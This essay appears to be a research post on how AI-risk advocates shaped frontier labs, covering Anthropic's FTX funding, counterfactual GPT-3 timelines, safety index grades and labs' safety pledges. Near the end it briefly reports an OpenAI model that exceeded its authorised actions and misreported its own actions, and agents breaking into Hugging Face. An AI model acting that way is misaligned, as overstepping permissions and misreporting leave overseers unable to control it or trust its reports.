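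Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led the second round. Anthropic said that Tallinn, McClave and the Center invested again, along with two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. FTX and its sister trading firm supplied about $500 million, or 71 per cent of what Anthropic raised in the two rounds. FTX's collapse that November revealed that the firms had been spending customers' deposits, so the $500 million probably came from customers who did not know they were investing in Anthropic.

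Ordinary investors were already paying for similar companies:

| Date | Company | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million | Tallinn |
| September 2021 | Cohere | $40 million | Index Ventures |
| February 2022 | Cohere | $125 million | Tiger Global |
| April 2022 | Adept | $65 million | Greylock, Addition |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | $580 million | Bankman-Fried |
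| May 2023 | Anthropic | $450 million | Spark Capital |
| June 2023 | Inflection | $1.3 billion | Microsoft, Nvidia and others |

Former Google researchers founded Cohere, and a former OpenAI vice-president ran Adept. Neither team could claim to have built GPT-3, as Amodei's group could. Venture capitalists still gave Cohere $125 million within nine months of Anthropic's first round, so they would very likely have given Amodei's group close to the amount that Tallinn and his friends did.

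Tallinn himself wrote, in a 2025 reply to Ellen, that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price. He has a motive to think this, since it would mean his money did no harm. But Ellen, who had good reason to resist the point, largely granted it, accepting that the founders could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere even in the year before ChatGPT.

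In April 2022, no ordinary fund was offering a young AI company anything like the $500 million that Anthropic got from FTX. Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman and Reid Hoffman started that year, raised an exceptional $225 million. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, so a large company might have provided the money, but it would probably have wanted a partnership in return, whereas Bankman-Fried accepted non-voting shares.

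Even so, Anthropic needed an unusual investor only for a short time. ChatGPT came out that November, and within a few months Google had put about $300 million into Anthropic. Amazon later invested $8 billion. Without FTX, Anthropic would have had less money for computing for perhaps a year. It had about 40 employees when FTX's money arrived and was already training the first version of Claude, so it would probably have survived that year, but it might have started 2023 further behind OpenAI.

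### An endorsement as well as a cheque

The first investors' endorsement may have mattered more to Anthropic than their money. The company invited a number of rationalists and effective altruists to invest small sums. One long-standing LessWrong writer declined an offer to invest at a $1 billion valuation, so as not to suggest that another AI lab was a good idea. As the writer remembers it, small investors would have had no votes, and someone not known for worrying about AI risk would have voted on their behalf. The founders seemed to the writer to want the community's implicit approval.

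The safety community's approval helped Anthropic hire. In 2021 at most a few hundred people knew how to train very large language models or wanted to study their dangers, and many of those who cared about safety were guided by people like Tallinn. Another forum commenter claims that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because safety people seemed to endorse it, and that this endorsement accounts for much of the company's value. Tallinn thinks investors like him plausibly helped with the first hires, but he isn't sure. Nobody has published a survey of why those people joined. The employee who criticised Hao says they joined because they saw Anthropic as an exceptionally good way to make AI go well for humanity.

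This kind of support would have been much harder to replace than Tallinn's money, which a venture capitalist could have matched. A venture capitalist could not credibly have told a worried researcher that working at an AI company was the responsible thing to do.

### If the community had not been there

If nobody from the community had offered money or approval in 2021, the founders, with the same history and the same opinion of Altman, would have had three obvious choices.

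Amodei and his group could have stayed at OpenAI. It had made him a vice-president of research and given his team more computing power than almost any researchers had ever had. But he had lost the arguments he cared about most, and his group had begun to doubt that it was worth arguing further. They might have stayed another year while they looked for money, but they thought the chief executive was dangerous and probably would not have stayed long.

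The group might instead have joined Google. Their colleague Geoffrey Irving had left OpenAI's safety team for Google's DeepMind in October 2019, bringing a memo that argued for larger language models. Google could have offered the group plenty of chips, but Hao reports that its leaders refused to pool their computers for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. The group had also just left OpenAI because they could not control what it did with their work, so they had little reason to hand that work to a much bigger company.

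That leaves a company with commercial backers, which is the most likely outcome. The table shows that the money existed, Schmidt's investment shows that someone outside effective altruism wanted to invest, and the founders believed they had to start soon or not at all. But the company would have been different. As Tallinn understands it, Amodei and the others did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. Anthropic finished a chatbot in 2022 and kept it for research. A venture fund that had paid for that model would have pressed Anthropic to turn it into a product. If Anthropic had given in, the public excitement that began with ChatGPT might have begun some months earlier with Claude. In that respect, the community's money may have slowed the race a little.

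The answer changes if the community had never existed. Amodei might still have gone into AI for the sake of medicine, and might still have fallen out with Altman. But he would not have spent years discussing how to control a superintelligence, OpenAI would probably not have had his safety team, and the group that left would have lacked its stated purpose. OpenAI itself might not have existed. Some of the same people might eventually have founded an AI company, as talented employees of a successful lab often do, but it would have resembled Anthropic much less than OpenAI does.

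### Ellen's case against the founders

Ellen came to regret that the community had helped Anthropic. In 2025 he made a case against its founders that he acknowledged was one-sided. He called them moderate accelerationists, people who sped up AI while giving safety as their reason, and argued that they had done so twice.

They did it first at OpenAI. According to Hao's account, which Ellen draws on, Amodei wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss their values with it and correct it. GPT-1 was too weak for this, so he and other safety researchers helped train bigger models. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a computer that Microsoft was about to deliver, when a few dozen was considered a lot. Some colleagues proposed scaling up in smaller steps. Amodei replied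 that OpenAI should make its model as large as possible, as fast as possible, then delay releasing it so there would be time to make it safe before anyone else caught up.

Ellen objects that a lead gives a lab time only if the lab keeps its methods secret. In January 2020 a group that included four of Anthropic's eight future founders published the scaling laws, which let every competitor predict how much a model would improve with more data, parameters and computing power. That June OpenAI began to sell access to GPT-3, which Amodei had not intended. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and holds Amodei's circle responsible for much of that.

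In 2023 Anthropic told investors that it would spend $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as any then available. Ellen and his friends in AI safety had expected something more restrained, and learned of the plan from a journalist. Anthropic later sold models that could read longer documents than ChatGPT, write code for large projects and operate a web browser.

The first charge is much stronger than the second. Nobody disputes that Amodei pushed for GPT-3 or that his colleagues published the scaling laws, though Ellen concedes that Sutskever officially directed the work and that Alec Radford, who led it with Amodei, had made no public commitment to safety. On the second charge, Ellen admits that none of Anthropic's new features went far beyond what others had, and that it released models less recklessly than OpenAI. Any harm would have to come from competition,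 which is harder to measure. If GPT-3 was the mistake, the community made it by sending people worried about AI risk to OpenAI, and Tallinn could not have undone it by withholding his money in 2021.

Several people answered Ellen. The employee who joined in 2021 disputed many of his facts and said that Anthropic had done important safety research, but did not go into detail. Tallinn, who had discussed his decision to invest with Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares at about the time he made it, said it was not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused. He puts his profits from AI into AI safety, and he expects that work to need more money if AI advances quickly. This defends his investment only if he was right that others would have taken his place, because a donor who helps cause a problem does not make up for it just by paying to study it.

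Another commenter argued that Ellen had the priorities backwards, because when people who worry about AI refuse to build it, the main effect is to leave the work to people who worry less, and the delay is small by comparison. For example, if 100 people could train the largest models and the ten who were worried left, the work might slow by a tenth, but nobody still doing it would be worried.

The arithmetic is right for ten average researchers, but Amodei's group was leading the largest project in the field. In Hao's account, some of their colleagues at OpenAI wanted to go more slowly than they did.

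## Which other organisations would have built large models, and when?

Google, Facebook and Baidu could also train large neural networks, and were far richer than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The people who set up their AI labs showed no sign of fearing AGI. These companies would have worked on the same technology even if no one had listened to the AI-risk advocates. Their record is the best guide to who would have built large models instead, and how much later.

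### Labs with and without ties

| Lab | Year | Founders | First money | Documented link to the AI-risk network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious | 2010 | Scott Phoenix, Dileep George | Founders Fund | Thiel's firm and Good Ventures invested |
| Google Brain | 2011 | Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado | Google | A Singularity Summit speaker ran the division where it began |
| Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning | 2013 | Kai Yu | Baidu | None known among its founders |
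| Facebook AI Research | 2013 | Mark Zuckerberg, Yann LeCun | Facebook | None known |
| Mistral | 2023 | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | €105 million, led by Lightspeed | Indirect: Mensch came from DeepMind |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | His hedge fund, High-Flyer | None known |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and others | Musk and private investors | Musk funded the Future of Life Institute and co-founded OpenAI |
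| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and others | Sutskever co-founded OpenAI |

By the end of 2013, three large companies were paying for neural network research out of their own profits. Some of the people in charge of it thought the warnings were silly. Ng, who helped start Google Brain and later ran Baidu's AI research, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Summit speaker in the table is Sebastian Thrun, and nothing suggests that the Summit influenced Google Brain.

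Before ChatGPT, almost every well-funded independent start-up that openly aimed at general intelligence had a founder or an early investor from the network. One exception was Numenta, which Jeff Hawkins, who was known for the Palm handheld computer, founded in 2005 without Thiel's backing. It set out to build machines on the principles of the human cortex, but never trained anything like a large language model. After ChatGPT, start-ups no longer needed the network's money. Venture capitalists backed Mistral, for example, within weeks of its founding.

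Vicarious is a reason not to overstate the effect of the network's money. Thiel's firm backed Vicarious and another AGI company at about the same time, and only the other company ever led the field. Vicarious's founders distrusted big general-purpose neural networks and tried to copy the structure of the brain's visual system. The company gradually moved into robotics, and Google's parent company bought it in 2022.

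xAI and Safe Superintelligence belong with the network's labs, because both founders came out of OpenAI and started again after falling out with it. They add to whatever effect OpenAI had. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. It belongs to SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called.

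### What Chinese labs can and cannot show

DeepSeek looks like an ideal comparison for labs whose founders knew AI-risk advocates. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money in quantitative trading and had no known contact with anyone who warned about AI. His fund bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before ChatGPT came out, and he went on to build models nearly as good as the best American ones. If someone like him could do this, perhaps the advocates made no difference.

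By the time Liang bought his chips, Google had published the transformer and OpenAI had published GPT-3, so anyone could read that very large language models worked. A lab that follows published methods can be evidence that people who don't fear AI are willing to build it, but not that they would have built it first.

Chinese developers may also have learned from the American models themselves through distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from Alibaba. In September, American authorities accused Chinese companies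 of distillation on an industrial scale.

How much distillation helped the Chinese labs is in dispute. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese companies called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, data and model design. The US government was tightening its restrictions on chip sales to China that same week and had a reason to favour its view, and the other two sources have an obvious loyalty to the companies. But even if distillation was only one factor, the Chinese labs still depend partly on the American ones.

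American and Chinese labs now borrow from each other. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. The years before 2020 are therefore more useful for this question than the years since, because fewer people were copying the same leader.

### Google's invention and OpenAI's bet

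Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how much computing each improvement in language models has saved, and attributes 72 per cent of the gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of computing) to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which DeepMind worked out in 2022. So the most valuable single idea came from a company lab whose work did not depend on the AI-risk advocates.

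But the transformer's advantage depends on scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that, in the same experiments, a transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM when both used 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If the trend continues to 10<sup>23</sup>, roughly the scale of GPT-3, the advantage is more than 20,000-fold. That extrapolation runs about five orders of magnitude past the data, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, a researcher who trained only small transformers would have seen a good improvement but not a revolutionary one, and someone had to pay for a very large model to find out how much bigger the advantage could get.

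Baidu had some early evidence that models improve predictably with scale. In 2017 its researchers in California published a paper showing that errors in translation, speech and image recognition fall in a regular way as the training data grows. Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, had worked in that laboratory in 2014 and 2015, and has said that he first noticed there how reliably bigger speech models improved. The lab where he learned the idea that made GPT-3 possible had no ties to the network. Baidu did not train a language model of GPT-3's size until after OpenAI had.

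DeepMind was slow for a different reason. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering without intelligence, and DeepMind fell behind for a while around 2019. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, gave a slightly different account in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022). He said that a group at DeepMind started scaling up language models for alignment research soon after he joined, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". If he is right, DeepMind's large models also began partly as a safety project.

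Google came closest. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) gives the number of operations that went into several models of the period:

| Model | Developer | When it ran | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Google | September 2019 | 4.05 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Meena | Google | December 2019 | 1.12 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Switch Transformer | Google | October 2020 | 8.22 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

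Google trained Meena, a chatbot, on 1,024 of its own chips for 30 days. If it had run the same chips for 12 weeks instead, it would have matched the total computing used to train GPT-3 about three months before OpenAI published anything about that model. Google had the hardware and the engineers, but nobody there who could approve the expense saw enough reason to do so. Google's next big experiment used less computing than Meena.

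Cottier estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. This is a weighted average of three estimates: 25 months, from one reading of the trend in computing (weighted 30 per cent); 2 months, from another reading of the trend (50 per cent); and about a year, from a researcher's remark (20 per cent). The estimates vary too much for the average to be precise, but all three suggest that GPT-3 came early. Cottier thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI was willing to spend more.

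OpenAI also released a chatbot to the public before Google, which had been testing chatbots internally for years when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Mallaby writes that OpenAI rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot, so rivalry between two of the network's labs seems to have determined the timing. The launch reportedly caused a "code red" at Google. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reported that Google released a test version of its own chatbot on 6 February, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT.

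NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Pichai has a motive to make the delay sound short, but there is some support for his claim. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Meena, left Google in 2021 because they were frustrated by its caution, and founded Character.AI. They opened their chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. It became popular but didn't alarm Google, so a world without OpenAI would probably have had public chatbots by 2023, but not necessarily the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT.

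### How long a rival would have waited

A simple formula turns this history into a delay. Let C be what a training run cost the company that went first, and B the most that a rival would have spent on the same result. Let g be the factor by which the cost of equal performance falls each year. After t years the run costs C divided by g<sup>t</sup>. The rival can act when that has dropped to B, which gives

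delay = ln(C/B) / ln(g).

If the leader spent ten times what the rival would have, the delay is 2.1 years when costs fall by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3) and 6.8 years when they fall by a factor of 1.4 (g = 1.4). Researchers disagree widely about the value of g.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Chips get cheaper, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought 49 per cent more AI computing each year since 2023. With no better methods at all, g would be about 1.5. Most published estimates leave chips out and count only how much less computing a given result needs:

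- An estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, has the computing requirement halving every 8.4 months, or falling 2.7-fold a year.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6, but its different methods produce anything from 1 to 50.
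- Epoch AI's newsletter on the subject offers a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the top, and *The Closing Window* (2026) uses it as the upper end of its range of 3 to 60.

To get g from any of these, one has to multiply by the improvement in chips.

Two direct cost comparisons avoid that step. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, who found that matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. For GPT-3, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, from Rethink Priorities, the think tank behind Cottier's research, puts the cost of the final training run at $12 million. Meta's copy, OPT-175B, cost $1.7 million two years later, a fall of 2.7-fold a year.

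If the number of operations is a proxy for cost, C/B is 2.8 when GPT-3 is compared with Meena and 7.8 when it is compared with T5. Meena is the right comparison for a world in which only GPT-3 was missing. But Google built Meena ten months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, so T5, which owed less to OpenAI's approach, is the better comparison for a world without OpenAI.

| Basis for g | g | Delay from Meena (C/B = 2.8) | Delay from T5 (C/B = 7.8) | Delay if C/B = 10 |
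|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips alone | 1.5 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 5.8 years |
| Cost of matching GPT-2 | 2.5 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Computing halves every 8.4 months, with cheaper chips | 4 | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess, with cheaper chips | 15 | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 0.9 years |
| MIRI's catch-up estimate, with cheaper chips | 89 | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |

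The highest values of g don't suit this question, because MIRI measured how quickly followers catch up with a leader when they can read its papers and train on its model's answers. Training a small model on a larger one's answers, called distillation, can save a great deal of computing. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities for 3 per cent of the computing. If nobody had built the large model, there would have been no teacher. A g between 2.5 and 4 is more plausible. On that estimate, a GPT-3 from Google would have come about 9 to 13 months late if GPT-3 alone had been missing, and a year and a half to a little over two years late if OpenAI had never existed.

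Cottier reached a similar answer by judgment. He thought that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, somebody else would have made one of the two discoveries about 6 months later, with a 90 per cent chance that the delay would be between 1 and 18 months. Many estimates would fall within such a wide range, but a delay of five or ten years for GPT-3 alone looks very unlikely by either method.

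### Things the formula ignores

The formula assumes that a rival acts as soon as it can afford to. Google could afford GPT-3 in 2019 and did not build it. Rethink Priorities concluded that Google and DeepMind held back because they did not know how useful such models would be, rather than because they lacked money, data or engineering. Cheaper computing helps with that only indirectly, by letting more people try larger models until someone discovers how useful they are. If Google's managers had stayed unconvinced, the delay could have been longer than any in the table's middle rows.

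B also changes over time. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. If a rival's budget grows by a factor b each year, the delay becomes ln(C/B) / (ln g + ln b). For a tenfold gap and g = 2.5, a budget growing 2.4-fold a year cuts the delay from 2.5 years to 1.3, while one growing 20 per cent a year cuts it to 2.1. The slower rate may be more realistic for a world without OpenAI, because much of the actual growth in spending came from companies trying to keep up with one another.

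For the same reason, B can't be taken from what rivals spent later. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of the final training run at $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. That gap would imply a delay of only about four months at g = 2.5, but Google spent its money after ChatGPT had alarmed the company.

Estimates of C vary widely. Rethink Priorities put all the computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts and experiments, at $49 million. Cottier and colleagues later put the hardware cost of the whole project at $4 million, counting only the share of the chips' useful life that it used up. The difference matters less if B is counted the same way as C, because the formula uses only their ratio. But a rival with no example to follow would have had to pay for more failed attempts.

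The formula's most serious omission is the labs' own effect on g, since they helped to produce the savings that it treats as external. Nvidia's Megatron software, which Meta used to copy GPT-3 cheaply, began as an attempt to build on GPT-2. The transformer's largest savings appear only in very large models, so nobody would have obtained them without a company that trained such models. Without the labs, g would therefore have been lower and the delay longer. How much lower is unknown, but chips alone would have kept g at about 1.4, and Google would have continued to improve its methods for translation and search.

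The calculation also covers only one model. Delaying GPT-3 by two years would not necessarily have delayed AGI by two years, because later models could have caught up on cheaper hardware.

### Who would have led, and from where

Google is the obvious candidate. It had invented the transformer and had designed and installed four generations of its own AI chips by 2021. It had also trained the largest language model outside OpenAI. Without the advocates, large language models would most likely have come from Google's offices in Mountain View around 2022, as a way to improve search and translation. San Francisco would not have had OpenAI or Anthropic, but the technology would still have come from the Bay Area.

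Facebook and Microsoft were the most likely other organisations to build large models. Cottier lists nine models comparable to GPT-3 that other groups had built by the spring of 2022. DeepMind and Google built two each, Microsoft and Nvidia built one together, and AI21 in Israel, Naver in South Korea, and Inspur and Baidu in China built one each. All nine came after GPT-3, and Microsoft was by then a large investor in OpenAI, but the list still shows that many organisations could build such a model once they believed it was worth building, and that most of them had no connection to the advocates.

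Britain would have lost the most. Hassabis kept DeepMind in London against his investors' wishes, and no other British company was close to the frontier. France might have lost less. Facebook opened a research lab in Paris in 2015, and two of Mistral's three founders worked there. That part of the French industry did not depend on the advocates.

China would probably not have taken the lead. Its companies had the engineers, and Baidu had seen the value of scale as early as anyone, but the Chinese models on Cottier's list came more than a year after GPT-3 and used the design that Google had published. If American companies had moved more slowly, Chinese companies would have had less to follow. They could still have finished closer behind, because a two-year delay in large models might have given the US government less reason to restrict their supply of advanced chips, as it began doing in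 October 2022. But if the restrictions had come at the same time anyway, Chinese companies would have had less time to build large models before them.

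## Did the founders' concern make their labs more careful?

Companies whose founders came from the AI-risk network mostly score better on published safety measures than other companies. But they are also among the best funded and have some of the most capable models, and the best-known scorecard comes from an institute that is part of the same network.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a questionnaire to the companies, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0. The experts weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute published only the average grades.

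The table shows some of these Future of Life Institute grades and the date of each company's first safety framework, a document in which the company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them.

| Company | Founder's link to the network | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | First framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | September 2023 |
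| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C | D+ | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C | D | May 2024 |
| Meta | None known | D+ (1.32) | D- | F | February 2025 |
| Z.ai | None known | D- (0.88) | C- | F | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | None known | D- (0.87) | C- | F | None |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | F | F | February 2025, as a draft |
| DeepSeek | None known | F (0.47) | D- | F | None |
| Mistral | Indirect | F (0.33) | F | F | No full one |

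DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic take the top three places in the Index. Three companies named in advance would do that by chance once in 84 tries. But xAI belongs in the group too, because Musk warned about AI in public before Altman did and once funded the institute that publishes the Index. With xAI included, four companies chosen at random would have an equal or lower sum of places about once in 18 tries. Even that figure overstates the evidence that founders' concern affected the grades, because Anthropic and xAI both grew out of OpenAI and are hardly separate cases.

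The gap in the experts' grades was small for current harms, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C and Z.ai and Alibaba a C-. It was much larger for information sharing, where the three leaders got a B+ and two B-s and no other company got above a D+. The Index is therefore stronger evidence that the leaders write more about safety than that their models do less damage.

The institute's link to Anthropic probably biased its grades less than it might seem. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the institute, led Anthropic's first funding round, but the institute's chairman and its president both signed a public attack on Anthropic in November. Any bias more likely comes from what the institute counts as safety. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm chatbots already do. That criticism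 may be fair, but Anthropic's B- for current harms was the best grade in that area.

Mistral instead complains that the Index penalises open models, which anyone can download and alter, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have also released open models. Among these nine companies, having no founder from the network nearly always coincides with releasing open models, so nobody can tell from the grades which of the two matters.

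### What the labs published and signed

The dates of the frameworks are better evidence than the grades, because no law required a framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first, OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind five months after that. Meta and xAI waited until February 2025, the deadline that 16 companies had accepted at a summit in Seoul the year before. Mistral had also accepted the deadline, but in 2026 the Index's reviewers were still asking it for a full framework.

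The limited measurements of research output point the same way. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They did not count other companies' papers, so their data can't show how the three labs compare with the rest of the industry. By contrast, the Index's reviewers found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI.

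In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hassabis, Legg, Altman, Sutskever and Dario Amodei all signed. None of Meta's leaders signed, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed such fears. Musk did not sign either, although the organisers invited him. Mistral was only weeks old, and neither DeepSeek nor xAI had yet been announced, so their absence is not evidence of their views.

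Signing a statement is easy. The following month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act. Reviewers in the 2026 Index made a similar complaint about Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, saying that their leaders' reassuring words did not match the companies' commercial conduct or lobbying. The early promises of all three of the network's labs are a harder test, because they later became expensive to keep.

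### DeepMind's terms of sale

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for safeguards as well as computing power. In Mallaby's account, Google agreed to keep their technology out of military use and to set up a safety board with outside members. Musk hosted the board's first and only meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. He had already agreed in June to Altman's plan for a rival lab, and the two announced OpenAI in December.

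Hassabis and Suleyman then tried to give DeepMind a legal structure that Google could not overrule. Mallaby describes years of secret negotiations, code-named Project Mario, over a company with independent directors and a duty to the public. Reid Hoffman offered $1 billion in case they left Google. But DeepMind depended on Google's money and chips, which even $1 billion would not have replaced for long. The talks ended in 2021 with DeepMind still wholly owned by Google.

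Mallaby writes that Hassabis came to think he could do more for safety as a trusted insider than through any committee. That gave him real influence, but it depended on his continuing to run the lab. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that he would become chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over Google DeepMind under Sundar Pichai. The Index's reviewers had already complained that they could not tell which body inside the lab could stop a release that its executives wanted.

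The ban on military work has also ended. In February 2025, Google withdrew its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. It later agreed to let the US Department of War use its models with very few limits. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, says he tried to prevent this agreement, and he then resigned. DeepMind's founders cared enough about the dangers to make both conditions part of the sale, but they lacked the power to enforce them once Google owned the company.

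### OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety teams

OpenAI's founders had hoped to avoid that problem by giving the lab no owner. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The nonprofit's board kept control when OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. In November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

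In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors but owns only about 26 per cent of it, slightly less than Microsoft does. OpenAI had capped investors' returns since 2019 but no longer does.

The safety teams fared worse than the nonprofit. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new group, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to work out how to control a superintelligence within four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the group. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that spring, estimated in August that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the dangers of AGI there had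 left. He was a critic of the company by then, but nobody disputes the best-known departures.

In September 2026, however, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex the next month. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what it was authorised to do and the other of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

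This was a costly decision, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. But it came two months after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is also a bad product. Even a company whose founders had never worried about AI risk would have had good reason to hold the agent back. No rule forced the decision either, because OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group, a practice the Index's reviewers had recently advised the company to end.

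### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the strictest promise of the three. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if a model was about to reach the next level of danger before adequate protections were ready. This commitment applied whatever its rivals did, except in extreme emergencies.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Semafor reported that the company replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses, and that one executive saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead". The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company has also begun to revise the policy much more often. It lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and four more between February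 and May 2026.

The promise was meant for a time when Anthropic faced competition. If it had been years ahead, it could have paused and lost little. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely considered the change a broken commitment, and that some now think no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic's defence is that it needed flexibility. This is partly fair, because a rule written in 2023 about models nobody had seen was bound to fit some of them badly. But the company could have rewritten the conditions for stopping and kept the promise to stop.

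Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Few people have worked at both, so he is a better witness than most. Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, which could be true even if Coxon is right.

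The next month Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, published a list of complaints about Anthropic, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, the new scaling policy, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied with a list of choices that he said had cost the company money: support for California's AI safety law, strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and a clash with the Department of War. Mowshowitz (2026), who reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these choices were expensive but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

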